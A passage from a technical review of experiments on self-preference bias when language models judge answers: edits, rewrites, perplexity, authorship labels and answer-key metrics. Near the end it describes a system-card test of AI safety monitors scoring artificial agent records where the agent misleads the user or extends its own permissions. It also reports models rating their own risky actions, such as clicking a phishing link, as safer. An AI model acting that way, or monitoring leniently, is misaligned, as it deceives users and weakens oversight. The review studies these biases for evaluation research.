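Both columns change in the expected direction, but the sizes of the changes don't match. Mistral hardly ever identified its own answers to begin with, and its recognition fell by only about one point, yet its verdicts improved the most. Lost recognition is therefore unlikely to explain that improvement.

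The synonyms might also have made the answers worse, in which case any judge would favor them less. To check this, Mahbub and Feng gave the same original and edited answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair. The edit affected every judge more when the edited answer was its own. Thirty human raters also compared 500 answers with their edited versions and found no detectable difference in quality.

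This control is worth copying because it isolates the edit's effect on b. The edit can change both d and b for the judge that wrote the answer, but only d for outsiders, so subtracting the outsiders' change in log-odds from the author's leaves the change in b. Suppose the author's self-vote rate falls from 60% to 52%, a change of −0.33 in log-odds, while outsiders' support for the same answers falls from 50% to 48%, a change of −0.08. The edit has then lowered b by about 0.25.

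The comparison rules out a loss of quality that any judge would notice, but it doesn't show that the judge's recognition of its own text changed. The judge chose the two original words, so replacing them makes the text less predictable to that judge in particular. A judge that favors predictable text would react the same way even if it couldn't identify the author.

The edit can also make a judge stop voting for its own answer when that answer is correct. Across all pairs with one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3, so it must have lost more correct votes for its own answers than it gained for its rivals' answers.

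### When the judge paraphrases its rival

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Judges became better at identifying their own answers, and they chose their own wrong answers more often. This result is surprising if small changes in wording reduce self-preference, because removing the difference in style altogether should reduce it further.

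Mahbub and Feng attribute this to agreement. Answers that no longer differ in style still differ in what they claim, and the judge picks the claim it agrees with. They tested this by swapping the reasoning, so that the judge's chosen option appeared with the rival's reasoning and the rival's option with the judge's. The three stronger judges accepted the rival's correct option more often when it came with their own reasoning. The two weaker judges accepted it less often and became less accurate. Wording and agreement both seem to matter, and their relative weight depends on the judge.

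The judge's agreement with its own answer explains why the preference survives the paraphrase, but it explains less well why the preference grows. The judge agreed with that answer before the paraphrase too, when it could also use style as a cue. The paraphrase may have weakened the rival's case, since the judge was restating an argument for a conclusion it disagreed with. Outside judges could test this by comparing the same pairs before and after the paraphrase, as they did with the synonyms.

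A judge may vote for its own answer because it agrees with what the answer says, and it is debatable whether this should count as self-preference. If the answer contains a mistake, substituting another author's answer with the same mistake would show whether the judge accepts the mistake from any author. Hiding the author can't remove the effect of agreement on the vote, and there is no reason to remove it on questions where the judge is right.

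### Rewriting both answers in one style

A third model can rewrite both answers so that neither side's style has an advantage. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite answers to everyday instructions. They measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate a panel of other models gave them. The table shows this difference, in percentage points, before and after the rewrite.

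| Judge | Style of the rewrite | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The excess shrank by 30% to 61% but never disappeared, which suggests that style accounts for a substantial part of the bias and that content may account for some of the rest.

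Rewriting an answer changes it much more than replacing two words with synonyms, so there is more to check. The rewriter may correct a mistake, drop a detail or make a clumsy answer read well. Each of these changes d, the difference in quality between the answers, which affects the measured excess even if b, the judge's bias toward its own answer, stays the same. With b = 0.5, a judge's win rate is 12.2 points too high when the answers are equally good, but only 4.3 points too high when its own answer leads by 2 on the log-odds scale.

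To check that the rewrite preserved meaning, Chen, Wang and colleagues converted one model's answers into numerical representations before and after rewriting and plotted them in two dimensions. The two sets largely overlapped, so a wholesale change of subject is unlikely. But such a plot would hardly show a reversed conclusion or a wrong number in a single answer. Human raters or outside judges would be a stronger check.

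Code is easier to verify because the experimenter can run it. When Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle Python solutions, they discarded the 2% whose output no longer matched the original's on the test cases. After restyling, Llama 3.3 70B picked GPT-4o's correct solution over its own wrong one in 50% of pairs, up from 39%. Llama 3.1 70B's rate stayed at 37%.

The rewriter also adds its own style, so a rewrite can introduce the bias it was meant to remove if the rewriter is a judge, a candidate or a model related to either. Chen, Wang and colleagues removed DeepSeek-V3 from their reference panel for this reason. Rewriting also doesn't fully hide the original author. When Sun and colleagues had an outside model rephrase or translate the answers, a classifier could still identify the source more than 90% of the time. Experimenters should therefore repeat the self-recognition test on the rewritten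 text before treating the judge as blind to authorship.

### Familiar text

A preference for low-perplexity (easily predicted) text could produce self-preference without any self-recognition. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.83, as if the model were choosing among about three equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model.

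*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more than human experts did. Unlike the experts, GPT-4 also gave lower scores to summaries of high-perplexity articles. None of the summarising models had written those articles, so authorship cannot explain those lower scores.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* used pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. It grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, calculated separately for each judge, and compared the judge's choices with the human ones in each group. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six chose the more predictable answer about equally often whether or not the pair included their own answer.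 All six assigned lower perplexity to their own answers than to other models' answers.

The evidence has a large gap because perplexity was not available for GPT-4, which showed by far the most self-preference in the same paper. The explanation therefore rests on small models from 2023. The team added newer Llama models and found the same preference for predictable text, but the data contained no human judgments of those models' own answers.

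Later work suggests that familiarity is part of the explanation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges decide whether answers met specific requirements. They counted how often a judge passed a requirement that its own answer had failed, and divided this by the rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the quarter of answers most predictable to nine open-weight judges, the ratio was 1.48 on programming problems, 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on a test of following instructions. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, all three ratios should be close to 1. The programming result is evidence against that, but it isn't conclusive, because a judge's own code may still be the most predictable code within that quarter.

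Pombal and colleagues also asked the judges which answers were their own. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that a judge recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. On the instruction test, the two figures were close, at 1.16 and 1.09. Recognition could well explain the programming result, but so could guessing authorship from quality. A judge that mistakes faulty code for good code is likely both to pass it and to claim it as its own. The ratio also rose with length, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs to 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because faults in long programs are harder to find.

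Perplexity also explains only part of judges' general preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. Matching answers on perplexity therefore removes one cue but leaves others in place.

### Judging choices instead of prose

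An overview in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes self-preference as a real but small effect that varies between judges and comes largely from style. If so, judges should show little self-preference on tasks where the candidates write no prose.

The story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues used such a task. They started with 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Ten models each selected 20 sentences as the most useful for a single story and did this 30 times, giving 300 selections. All ten models then scored every selection three times without labels, for a total of 9,000 runs. They gave scores from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another and whether the story seemed worth telling. The team shuffled the sentences and the criteria on every run.

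The selections had no wording of their own, but they still reflected the model that made them. Two selections by GPT-5.5 typically shared 11 or 12 of their 20 sentences, while random selections would share about two. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the five most similar ones identified the correct model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

The raw gaps between a judge's average score for its own selections and for everyone else's went in both directions:

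| Judge | Own | Others' | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.88 | 3.79 | +1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.78 | 4.92 | +0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.86 | 4.34 | +0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.01 | 3.50 | +0.51 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.73 | 4.49 | +0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.41 | 4.21 | +0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.51 | 5.47 | +0.04 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.94 | 6.02 | −0.08 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.68 | 4.35 | −0.67 |
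| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.75 | 4.65 | −0.90 |

To separate self-preference from quality, the team fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates an overall effect while allowing for differences between groups:

score = β₀ + βS × is_self + judge + selector + selection + error

- β₀ is the overall average score.
- is_self is 1 when the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise, so βS is the average self-preference in points.
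- judge allows some judges to mark more harshly than others.
- selector allows some models to make better selections than others.
- selection allows a particular set of 20 sentences to be better or worse than its maker's average, and accounts for the fact that repeated scores of one set are related.
- error is whatever variation remains.

With all ten judges, βS was +0.181 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23). Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81% of their scores on two neighbouring marks for every criterion. Without those two, βS fell to +0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06).

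The two judges with almost no raw gap produced nearly the whole effect, probably because the statistical model assumes that every judge's scores respond equally to quality. Suppose a judge gives every selection 5.5, and the other judges rate its own selections a point below average. The model predicts that the judge will give its own selections 4.5 and counts the extra point as self-preference. A judge whose scores vary too little would cause a smaller version of the same error, so it is worth checking the spread of each judge's scores before fitting such a model.

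Removing judges can also look like a way to get a preferred result, so the team fitted another version that kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary by judge. The average was still +0.181, but its interval widened to [−0.08, 0.44], and the standard deviation between judges was 0.41. An average near zero may therefore combine judges that favour their own selections with others that mark them down.

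Chae and colleagues argue that the result counts against the familiarity account, because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. That may not hold if familiarity means low perplexity, because the sentences were the same for everyone and appeared in random order, so a judge's own selection need not have had a lower perplexity. The result is harder to reconcile with agreement as a general cause, since each selection reflected what its maker considered useful for a story, yet the judges did not favour their own on average. Agreement may matter more when a question has a correct answer and the judge has already committed to an answer. The scale was sensitive enough to register a bias, because the same judges gave higher marks to selections labelled as their own.

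## Telling the judge who wrote the answer

An experimenter can also study authorship by telling the judge who wrote an answer, truly or falsely, and checking whether the verdict changes. Because the text stays the same, the quality gap d cancels out of the comparison.

### Crossing the true author with the stated one

The basic design combines two true authors (the judge or another model) with two stated authors (the judge or another model), which makes four cells. Chae and colleagues used it on their sets of story ingredients, where blind judges had shown no clear self-preference on average. The mean scores, out of seven, were:

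| Who made the selection | Label: the judge's own | Label: another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label effect is the difference between the columns, 0.42 points in the top row and 0.43 in the bottom one. Both columns in a row use the same selection.

The author effect is the difference between the rows, here 0.01 and 0.02. Because it compares different selections, it reflects both their quality and any preference prompted by the content itself.

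The interaction is the difference between the two label effects, 0.42 − 0.43 = −0.01. A clearly negative interaction could mean that the judge already recognises its own work, so the label adds little. A clearly positive one could mean that a self-label has the most effect on content that looks like the judge's own.

The four labelled cells don't show which label changes the judge's scores. If the same selections score 4.5 with no label, "your own" raises scores and "another model's" has no effect. If they score 4.9, "your own" has no effect and "another model's" lowers scores. The experimenter needs a fifth, blind condition to tell these cases apart.

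### Ten judges and 4,800 runs

Chae and colleagues built 40 pairs of selections for each of ten judges. Each pair matched one of the judge's own selections with one by another model that the judge had scored almost equally when it wasn't told who made either. The two selections' average scores had to be within 0.25 points, and their scores on each of the four criteria within 1 point. The judge then scored each selection three times labelled "your own selection" and three times labelled as the work of "another language model", for 12 runs per pair and 4,800 in all. Each prompt showed one selection and named no model.

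The team estimated the effects with a mixed-effects model like the one it had used for the blind scores:

score = β₀ + βL × label + βA × author + βLA × label × author + judge + selection + error

Here label is 1 when the selection is labelled as the judge's own, and author is 1 when the judge actually made it. The estimates were +0.43 for the label, +0.02 for the author and −0.01 for the interaction, and only the label's estimate was clearly different from zero. The label had a larger effect on originality (0.53) and on how much the ingredients depended on one another (0.57) than on coherence (0.29) or whether the story was worth telling (0.32).

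The blind scores show the direction of the shift for each judge:

| Judge | Change under self-label | Change under other-label |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
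| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Six judges raised scores when told the answer was their own and lowered them when told it came from "another language model". Claude and DeepSeek raised scores under the self-label but showed no reliable change under the other label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the other label. Averaged over the judges, scores rose 0.15 points under the self-label and fell 0.28 under the other, so about two-thirds of the gap between the labels came from the lower scores for "another language model".

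That split is less certain than the gap itself, because the labelled prompts gave the judge more information than the author's identity. The self-label sentence also said that the selection had been made earlier as the most useful for writing a story, and the blind prompt did not include this. Llama's scores fell under both labels, so some of the change may come from the extra sentence. A better baseline would keep the sentence but not name the author.

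The team repeated the design with 90 research proposals, which an outside model had rewritten in a uniform style. On ten-point scales, a self-label raised the overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12. General favouritism would not lower feasibility. Perhaps a judge that rates an idea as more novel also rates it as harder to carry out. An experiment that measured only feasibility would have found the opposite bias.

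### Matching on the judge's own scores

Chae and colleagues treat the author effect as a manipulation check, a test of whether a step in the experiment worked as intended. If the matching worked, selections by the judge and by other models should receive similar scores under the same label, and they did.

This check provides no further evidence that blind self-preference is absent, because the selections were matched on the judge's own blind scores, which already contain any such preference. Suppose a judge gives its own selections an extra half point. In each matched pair, it would have scored the two selections equally, but an impartial judge would score the judge's own selection half a point lower. The author effect would still come out near zero. Matching on other judges' scores would leave the half point visible.

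Chance in the blind scores causes a smaller problem. Kimi K2.6 had scored its own selections 1.09 points above everyone else's. Pairing selections with equal scores therefore tends to match Kimi's weaker selections with its rivals' stronger ones, and some of those scores will have been low or high by luck. When the selections are scored again, their scores usually move back towards each group's average. If luck accounted for a fifth of the variation within each group, the scores in Kimi's pairs would move apart by about a fifth of 1.09, or 0.22 points, in favour of its own selections. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had scored its own selections 0.90 points lower, the shift would be 0.18 points the other way. Such errors can cancel in an average over ten judges, so it helps to report the author effect for each judge.

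Neither objection undermines the label effect, because it is measured by comparing each selection with itself, which doesn't require matching. Matching helps mainly with the interaction, by ensuring that the judge's own selections and the others start from similar points on the scale and have similar room to rise or fall.

### When the label is a model's name

The label "your own answer" conveys only that the judge wrote the answer. A model's name also conveys a reputation, and it works as a self-label only if the judge recognizes the name as its own.

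The earliest label swap, by Panickssery and colleagues in 2024, used names. They repeated their pairwise comparison of news summaries with the source of each summary named in brackets after it. The names were either correct or swapped. The study used two collections, XSUM (one-sentence summaries) and CNN/Daily Mail (three or four lines of highlights). The table shows each judge's average preference for the summary it had actually written.

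| Judge and collection | No names | True names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4, CNN | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, CNN | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, swapping the names reversed the preference of both GPT models. On CNN it did not, and the team saw no clear difference there. Log-odds give a slightly different picture. Half the difference between the log-odds under true and swapped names estimates the pull of the names, just as swapping the order isolates p. For GPT-4 it is 0.87 on XSUM and 0.33 on CNN. The names seem to have pulled GPT-4 in the same direction both times, but on CNN its preference for its own summaries was too strong for them to overturn. (These are rough figures, since they come from averaged probabilities.)

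Adding names raised Llama's preference for its own summaries from about even to 0.82 and 0.97, but swapping the names made no difference. If Llama had been responding to the names, swapping them should have changed its preference, so something else about the labelled runs must have affected it.

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, tested reputation more directly. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles, and each model then picked the best post per title. The models judged the posts without labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. Across the three labelled conditions, every model's posts carried each of the three names once. The table shows how often a judge picked its own posts.

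| Judge | No label | Own posts labelled "Gemini" | Own posts labelled "Claude" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 11% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 18% | 60% |

Under true labels, Claude's votes for its own posts rose by 13 points and Gemini's fell by 34. The paper describes this as stronger self-preference in Claude and self-deprecation in Gemini, but the table suggests that reputation explains nearly all of both changes. Changing the name from "Gemini" to "Claude" added 41 points with ChatGPT as judge, 40 with Gemini and 42 with Claude. If judges favored their own name, the change should have added more with Claude as judge and less with Gemini. ChatGPT even picked its own posts less often under its own name (45%) than under no name.

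Small differences mean little here because each of the ten titles is worth 10 points, and changing the name on one post also changed the names on its rivals. The general method is sound, though. It estimates the effect of a judge's own name as the change that name produces in the judge's verdicts minus the change it produces in other judges' verdicts on the same texts.

Even without naming the model, a label that says "another language model" instead of "you" tells the judge both that someone else wrote the text and that the writer was a machine. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Label Effects* that both people and model judges trusted the same information more when it was labeled as written by a human than by an AI. Some of the drop under Chae and colleagues' other-label could be a penalty for machine authorship, since their self-label did not mention a language model.

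Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, measured how much naming a source changes a model's ratings. They had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on political, social and health topics. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings: with no source, and attributed to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unspecified language model, and to each of the four models by name. Compared with no source, attributing a statement to a language model lowered agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2, but raised it by 0.60 for OpenAI's o3-mini. These effects are small, and attribution to "a person" also lowered agreement slightly for the first three models.

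The self-label had the opposite effect from the one in Chae and colleagues' experiment. Three of the four models agreed less with statements when told they had written them, whether or not they had, and only o3-mini agreed slightly more. Average agreement without a source was already above 90%, which left little room for a self-label to raise it. The effect also varied by topic. On the origin of COVID-19, Mistral's agreement was 98.3% with statements labelled as its own and about 94.5% to 94.8% with those labelled as another model's.

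### Ratings and decisions can differ

Most experiments that tell the judge who wrote an answer measure a score. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, also measured how models responded to a mistake. They showed each model a fixed answer, described as the model's own, as another assistant's or as having no named author. In one task, the model rated the answer's reliability from 1 to 7. In another, it saw a wrong answer and could correct it.

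Across 40 model versions, the same answer scored 0.105 points higher when it was labeled as the model's own than when it was labeled as another author's (95% interval 0.058 to 0.157). Compared with leaving the author unnamed, the "own" label raised the score by about 0.06 and the "other" label lowered it by about 0.05, though the interval for the decrease just includes zero. In the matched correction test, however, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels.

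A perfect score under both labels is weak evidence that the label has no effect, because the errors may have been easy to spot under either label. Satla and Nagaraj therefore also used 60 public reasoning questions on which models made mistakes. When 18 versions saw a wrong answer, their final answers were right 0.11 percentage points more often if the label said the wrong answer was their own (interval −1.25 to 1.45). Two further groups of versions gave differences of +1.48 and +0.21 points, also compatible with zero. A small effect is still possible, because the first group corrected answers labelled as its own 1.43 percentage points less often than answers with no named author (interval −2.81 to −0.08). It also again gave higher ratings under the self-label, by 0.10 points.

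An experimenter should therefore measure the output that the judge's users will act on. A shift of a tenth of a point on a rating scale may not matter when the judge is used to catch errors, but it can when the scores are used to rank close answers. Suppose two answers are equally good and each score varies randomly around the same average with a standard deviation of 1 point. Adding 0.105 to one answer's score makes that answer win 53% of the time, and adding the 0.43 from Chae and colleagues' experiment makes it win 62%.

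The effect may be larger when the judge rates its own action than when it rates its own answer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* tested ten models on 4,500 samples of ethical dilemmas, factual questions and computer tasks. After being made to click a phishing link, models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged the same action in isolation. This setup resembles an AI agent checking its own work, where the conversation shows who acted without a label.

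### Named-model tests in system cards

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the report Anthropic released with its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, describes two labelled tests. In one, Claude chose the best of several leading models from a set of benchmark scores. In the other, it chose its favourite from a group of poems, each attributed to a different model. Anthropic rotated the names across the scores and poems, so that no model was always paired with the best ones, and ran control prompts with code names in place of real names. The result is how much more likely Claude is to pick the option attributed to it when the prompt uses real names instead of code names.

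With benchmark scores, Sonnet 4.5 was slightly biased towards itself and Sonnet 4 much more so, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were biased against themselves. All four favoured the poem with their own name, Sonnet 4.5 the least. Rotation removes the quality gap, and the code names serve as the blind condition. The test has no judge from another developer. In Saraf and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT and Gemini also preferred posts labelled "Claude", so a Claude model's preference for that name may not be self-preference.

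The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a test closer to a real use. Anthropic uses Claude models to review records of other models' behaviour, and a reviewer might be lenient towards a model it believes to be itself or a related model. The testers asked each judge to score how safely an agent had behaved in a set of artificial records. In some records, the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or extending its own permissions. The testers told the judge that either Claude or another frontier model had produced the record. A smaller model that was not among the judges had actually produced all of them, so no judge was scoring its own work.

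Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient towards "Claude", especially when the system prompt reminded it that it was Claude. The reminder matters for any test with names, because a judge that doesn't connect the name with itself will show no self-preference for it. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was under 0.1 and not statistically significant. Because "Claude" names a series of models, the test measures self-preference and family preference together, which suits a company worried about either. A comparison between two labels can't distinguish leniency towards Claude from strictness towards its competitors.

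### What a judge may make of a label

The judge may not accept the label. If it can tell from the style that it did not write a text, a false self-label may have little effect, and the experiment will underestimate how much the judge's verdict changes when it does take a text to be its own. Story ingredients from a fixed list have no style that could contradict a label, which may be one reason why true and false labels worked equally well there. With ordinary prose, the experimenter can ask the judge in a separate conversation who wrote the labelled text, and check whether the effect is larger among judges that accept the label.

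Naming the author may also reveal the purpose of the test. Authorship is usually irrelevant to an answer's score, so a sentence about it stands out, and a model trained to be modest or impartial may overcorrect. This could contribute to the lower agreement under self-labels that Germani and Spitale found. Finding no self-preference with labels also doesn't rule it out without them, because a model may have learned to be careful when its own name appears and still favour its own writing when nothing identifies the author.

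Or the judge may treat the label as an instruction. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the label attributed it to "a person" and 0% when the label attributed it to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to hold a different view. The label led the model to assess whether the statement suited its author rather than whether it was sound. In a similar case, DeepSeek's agreement fell from 50% with no source to 0% when the label named DeepSeek itself.

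Chae and colleagues' self-label may have had a milder effect of this kind. The label described the 20 ingredients as the ones the judge had already picked as most useful, so a low score would contradict its earlier choice. A high score might then reflect consistency more than a preference for its own work. An experiment could separate the two by keeping the commitment and changing the author, for example by telling the judge that it had earlier endorsed another model's selection. If scores rise just as much, authorship is not the cause of the increase.

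## Using tasks with checkable answers

Changing the label on an answer shows whether authorship affects a verdict, but testing whether the judge was right to prefer its own answer requires questions whose answers can be checked. A script can compare the final result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, run code on a set of tests, or compare the option picked on a multiple-choice question with the correct one. None of these checks depends on the opinion of a human rater or another model.

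An answer key can classify a judge's vote for its own answer only when exactly one answer in the pair is correct. The vote is legitimate self-preference if the judge's answer is correct and harmful self-preference if the rival's is. When both answers are correct or both are wrong, the key provides no basis for preferring either.

### Eleven judges and seven fixed rivals

Chen and colleagues used 11 judges: five sizes of Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters), four Llama 3 models and two Gemma 2 models. The judges and their rivals answered 500 competition-style mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions sampled from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and the Python programming tasks in MBPP+. Each judge then saw a question, the judge's own answer and a rival's answer, without the models' names, and replied with a single token: "A", "B" or one for a tie.

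Each judge compared every pair in both orders. Picking the same winner twice counted as a win for that answer, as did a win in one order and a tie in the other. Picking a different winner in each order counted as a tie.

All 11 judges faced the same seven rivals: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Mistral Small, Phi-3.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. This matters because a judge's self-vote rate depends heavily on the opponent. On MATH500, Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answer over Mistral 7B's in 86.4% of pairs, but over GPT-4o's in only 15.8%. Qwen2.5 7B picked its own over Mistral 7B's in 61.4%. An experimenter who tested the large Qwen against GPT-4o and the small one against Mistral 7B would find that the small one voted for itself about four times as often. A milder form of this problem arises when models judge one another, because each judge faces every candidate except itself.

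Even with a fixed set of rivals, the judges aren't fully comparable. Harmful self-preference shows up only in pairs where the judge got the question wrong, and each judge gets different questions wrong.

### Three rates with different denominators

For one judge and one rival, let

- N be the number of pairs, and S the number in which the judge votes for itself
- R be the number of pairs where only the judge's answer is correct, and r its self-votes among them
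- W be the number of pairs where only the rival's answer is correct, and w the judge's self-votes among them

Chen and colleagues then define three rates, and average each over the seven rivals:

- self-preference ratio = S / N
- legitimate self-preference ratio = r / (r + w)
- harmful self-preference propensity = w / W

The self-preference ratio is the share of all comparisons, including ties, in which the judge votes for its own answer. The legitimate ratio is the share of these self-votes that were right, counting only those the answer key can mark right or wrong. The harmful propensity is the share of the judge's own wrong answers that it voted for anyway.

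Suppose a judge and a rival answer 500 questions. On 180, only the judge is right, and it votes for itself on 171 of them. On 20, only the rival is right, and the judge votes for itself on 16. On the other 300, both are right or both are wrong, and the judge votes for itself on 90. Its self-preference ratio is 277 / 500 = 55%, its legitimate ratio is 171 / 187 = 91%, and its harmful propensity is 16 / 20 = 80%. The legitimate ratio is high even though the judge usually votes for itself when only the rival is right, because that happens on just 20 questions.

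The legitimate ratio also needs to be compared with R / (R + W), the share of pairs in which the judge's answer was the correct one. That share is 90% for these 200 pairs, so a ratio of 91% is only one percentage point above what a judge would get by always voting for itself. A judge that tossed a coin would also be expected to get 90%, with 90 right self-votes and 10 wrong ones.

The choice of rival can move both rates in the same direction, which makes one look better and the other worse. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B had a legitimate ratio of 45% against GPT-4o and 96% against Gemma 2 2B. Its harmful propensity was 21% against GPT-4o and 54% against Gemma. More than half of its votes for itself against GPT-4o were wrong, but it was much more likely to vote against its own wrong answer when the rival was GPT-4o than when it was Gemma.

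### Better solvers, and what they do when wrong

The table gives Chen and colleagues' results on MATH500 for seven of the judges, in percent. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picked the correct answer when exactly one was correct.

| Judge | Self-preference ratio | Legitimate ratio | Harmful propensity | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.9 | 51.8 | 32.7 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 76.1 | 29.5 | 66.9 |
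| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3 | 96.6 | 34.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26.5 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.5 | 93.5 | 56.9 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.3 | 97.7 | 71.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.2 | 97.3 | 86.2 | 92.4 |

Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. They also voted for themselves more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. On MATH500, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B were right in about 95% to 97% of the self-votes that could be marked (the paper's text gives slightly lower figures than its tables). On MMLU and MBPP+, they were right in 81% to 89%. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models favour themselves mostly because their answers are better.

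Part of the link between solving and judging comes from the design. Every pair contains the judge's own answer, and a strong solver's answer is usually correct, so a judge that always chose its own answer would score as more accurate as it got better at solving problems. Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy on MATH500 was 92.4%, but when its own answer was wrong, it chose the correct one at most 14% of the time.

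The largest Qwen2.5 judge had a harmful propensity of 86% on mathematics, the highest in the study, compared with 73% on MMLU and 63% on MBPP+. Across the 11 judges, harmful propensity tended to rise with skill, clearly on mathematics and MMLU and weakly on code. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence that grows with capability. The trend on mathematics depends a good deal on the model family, though. Within Qwen2.5, harmful propensity rises from about 57% for the two smallest models to 86% for the largest, while all four Llama models fall between 29% and 40%, in no clear order.

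The 86% also comes from a judge that had to give its verdict without reasoning first. Five of the other judges had lower harmful propensities on mathematics when they reasoned before the verdict, but Chen and colleagues didn't test Qwen2.5 72B that way. The 86% doesn't show that authorship was the cause either, because Roytburg and colleagues found that judges often vote for other models' wrong answers too.

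The published figures also include two rates that can't come from the same verdicts. On MATH500, Qwen2.5 3B voted for itself over Mistral 7B in 1.6% of pairs, or 8 votes, and its legitimate ratio was 100%, so none of those votes backed a wrong answer. But its harmful propensity against Mistral was 71%, which requires some wrong self-votes. Chen and colleagues probably gave the judges no tie option when they measured harmful propensity, although its definition includes one. If so, Qwen2.5 72B's harmful propensity of 86% isn't comparable with its self-preference ratio of 55%, even though the paper presents them side by side.

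Single-answer judging shows a similar pattern. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), 21 models solved problems from nine benchmarks and then marked solutions, one at a time, as correct or incorrect. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted wrong solutions from themselves and their own family more often, and wrong solutions from other families slightly less often. General leniency can't explain both trends, but problem difficulty might, because a strong model and its relatives are likely to make their mistakes on harder problems. Even across families, judges accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own, so a shared way of reasoning may matter as much as authorship.

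### Splitting the net bias into two errors

With an answer key, it's tempting to subtract the share of pairs in which the judge's answer really is better from its self-vote rate. Roytburg and colleagues show that this net bias combines two opposite errors. Let a be the share of pairs in which the judge's answer is better, u its average preference for its own answer in those pairs, and v its average preference for its own answer in the rest. Then

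net bias = [a × u + (1 − a) × v] − a = (1 − a) × v − a × (1 − u)

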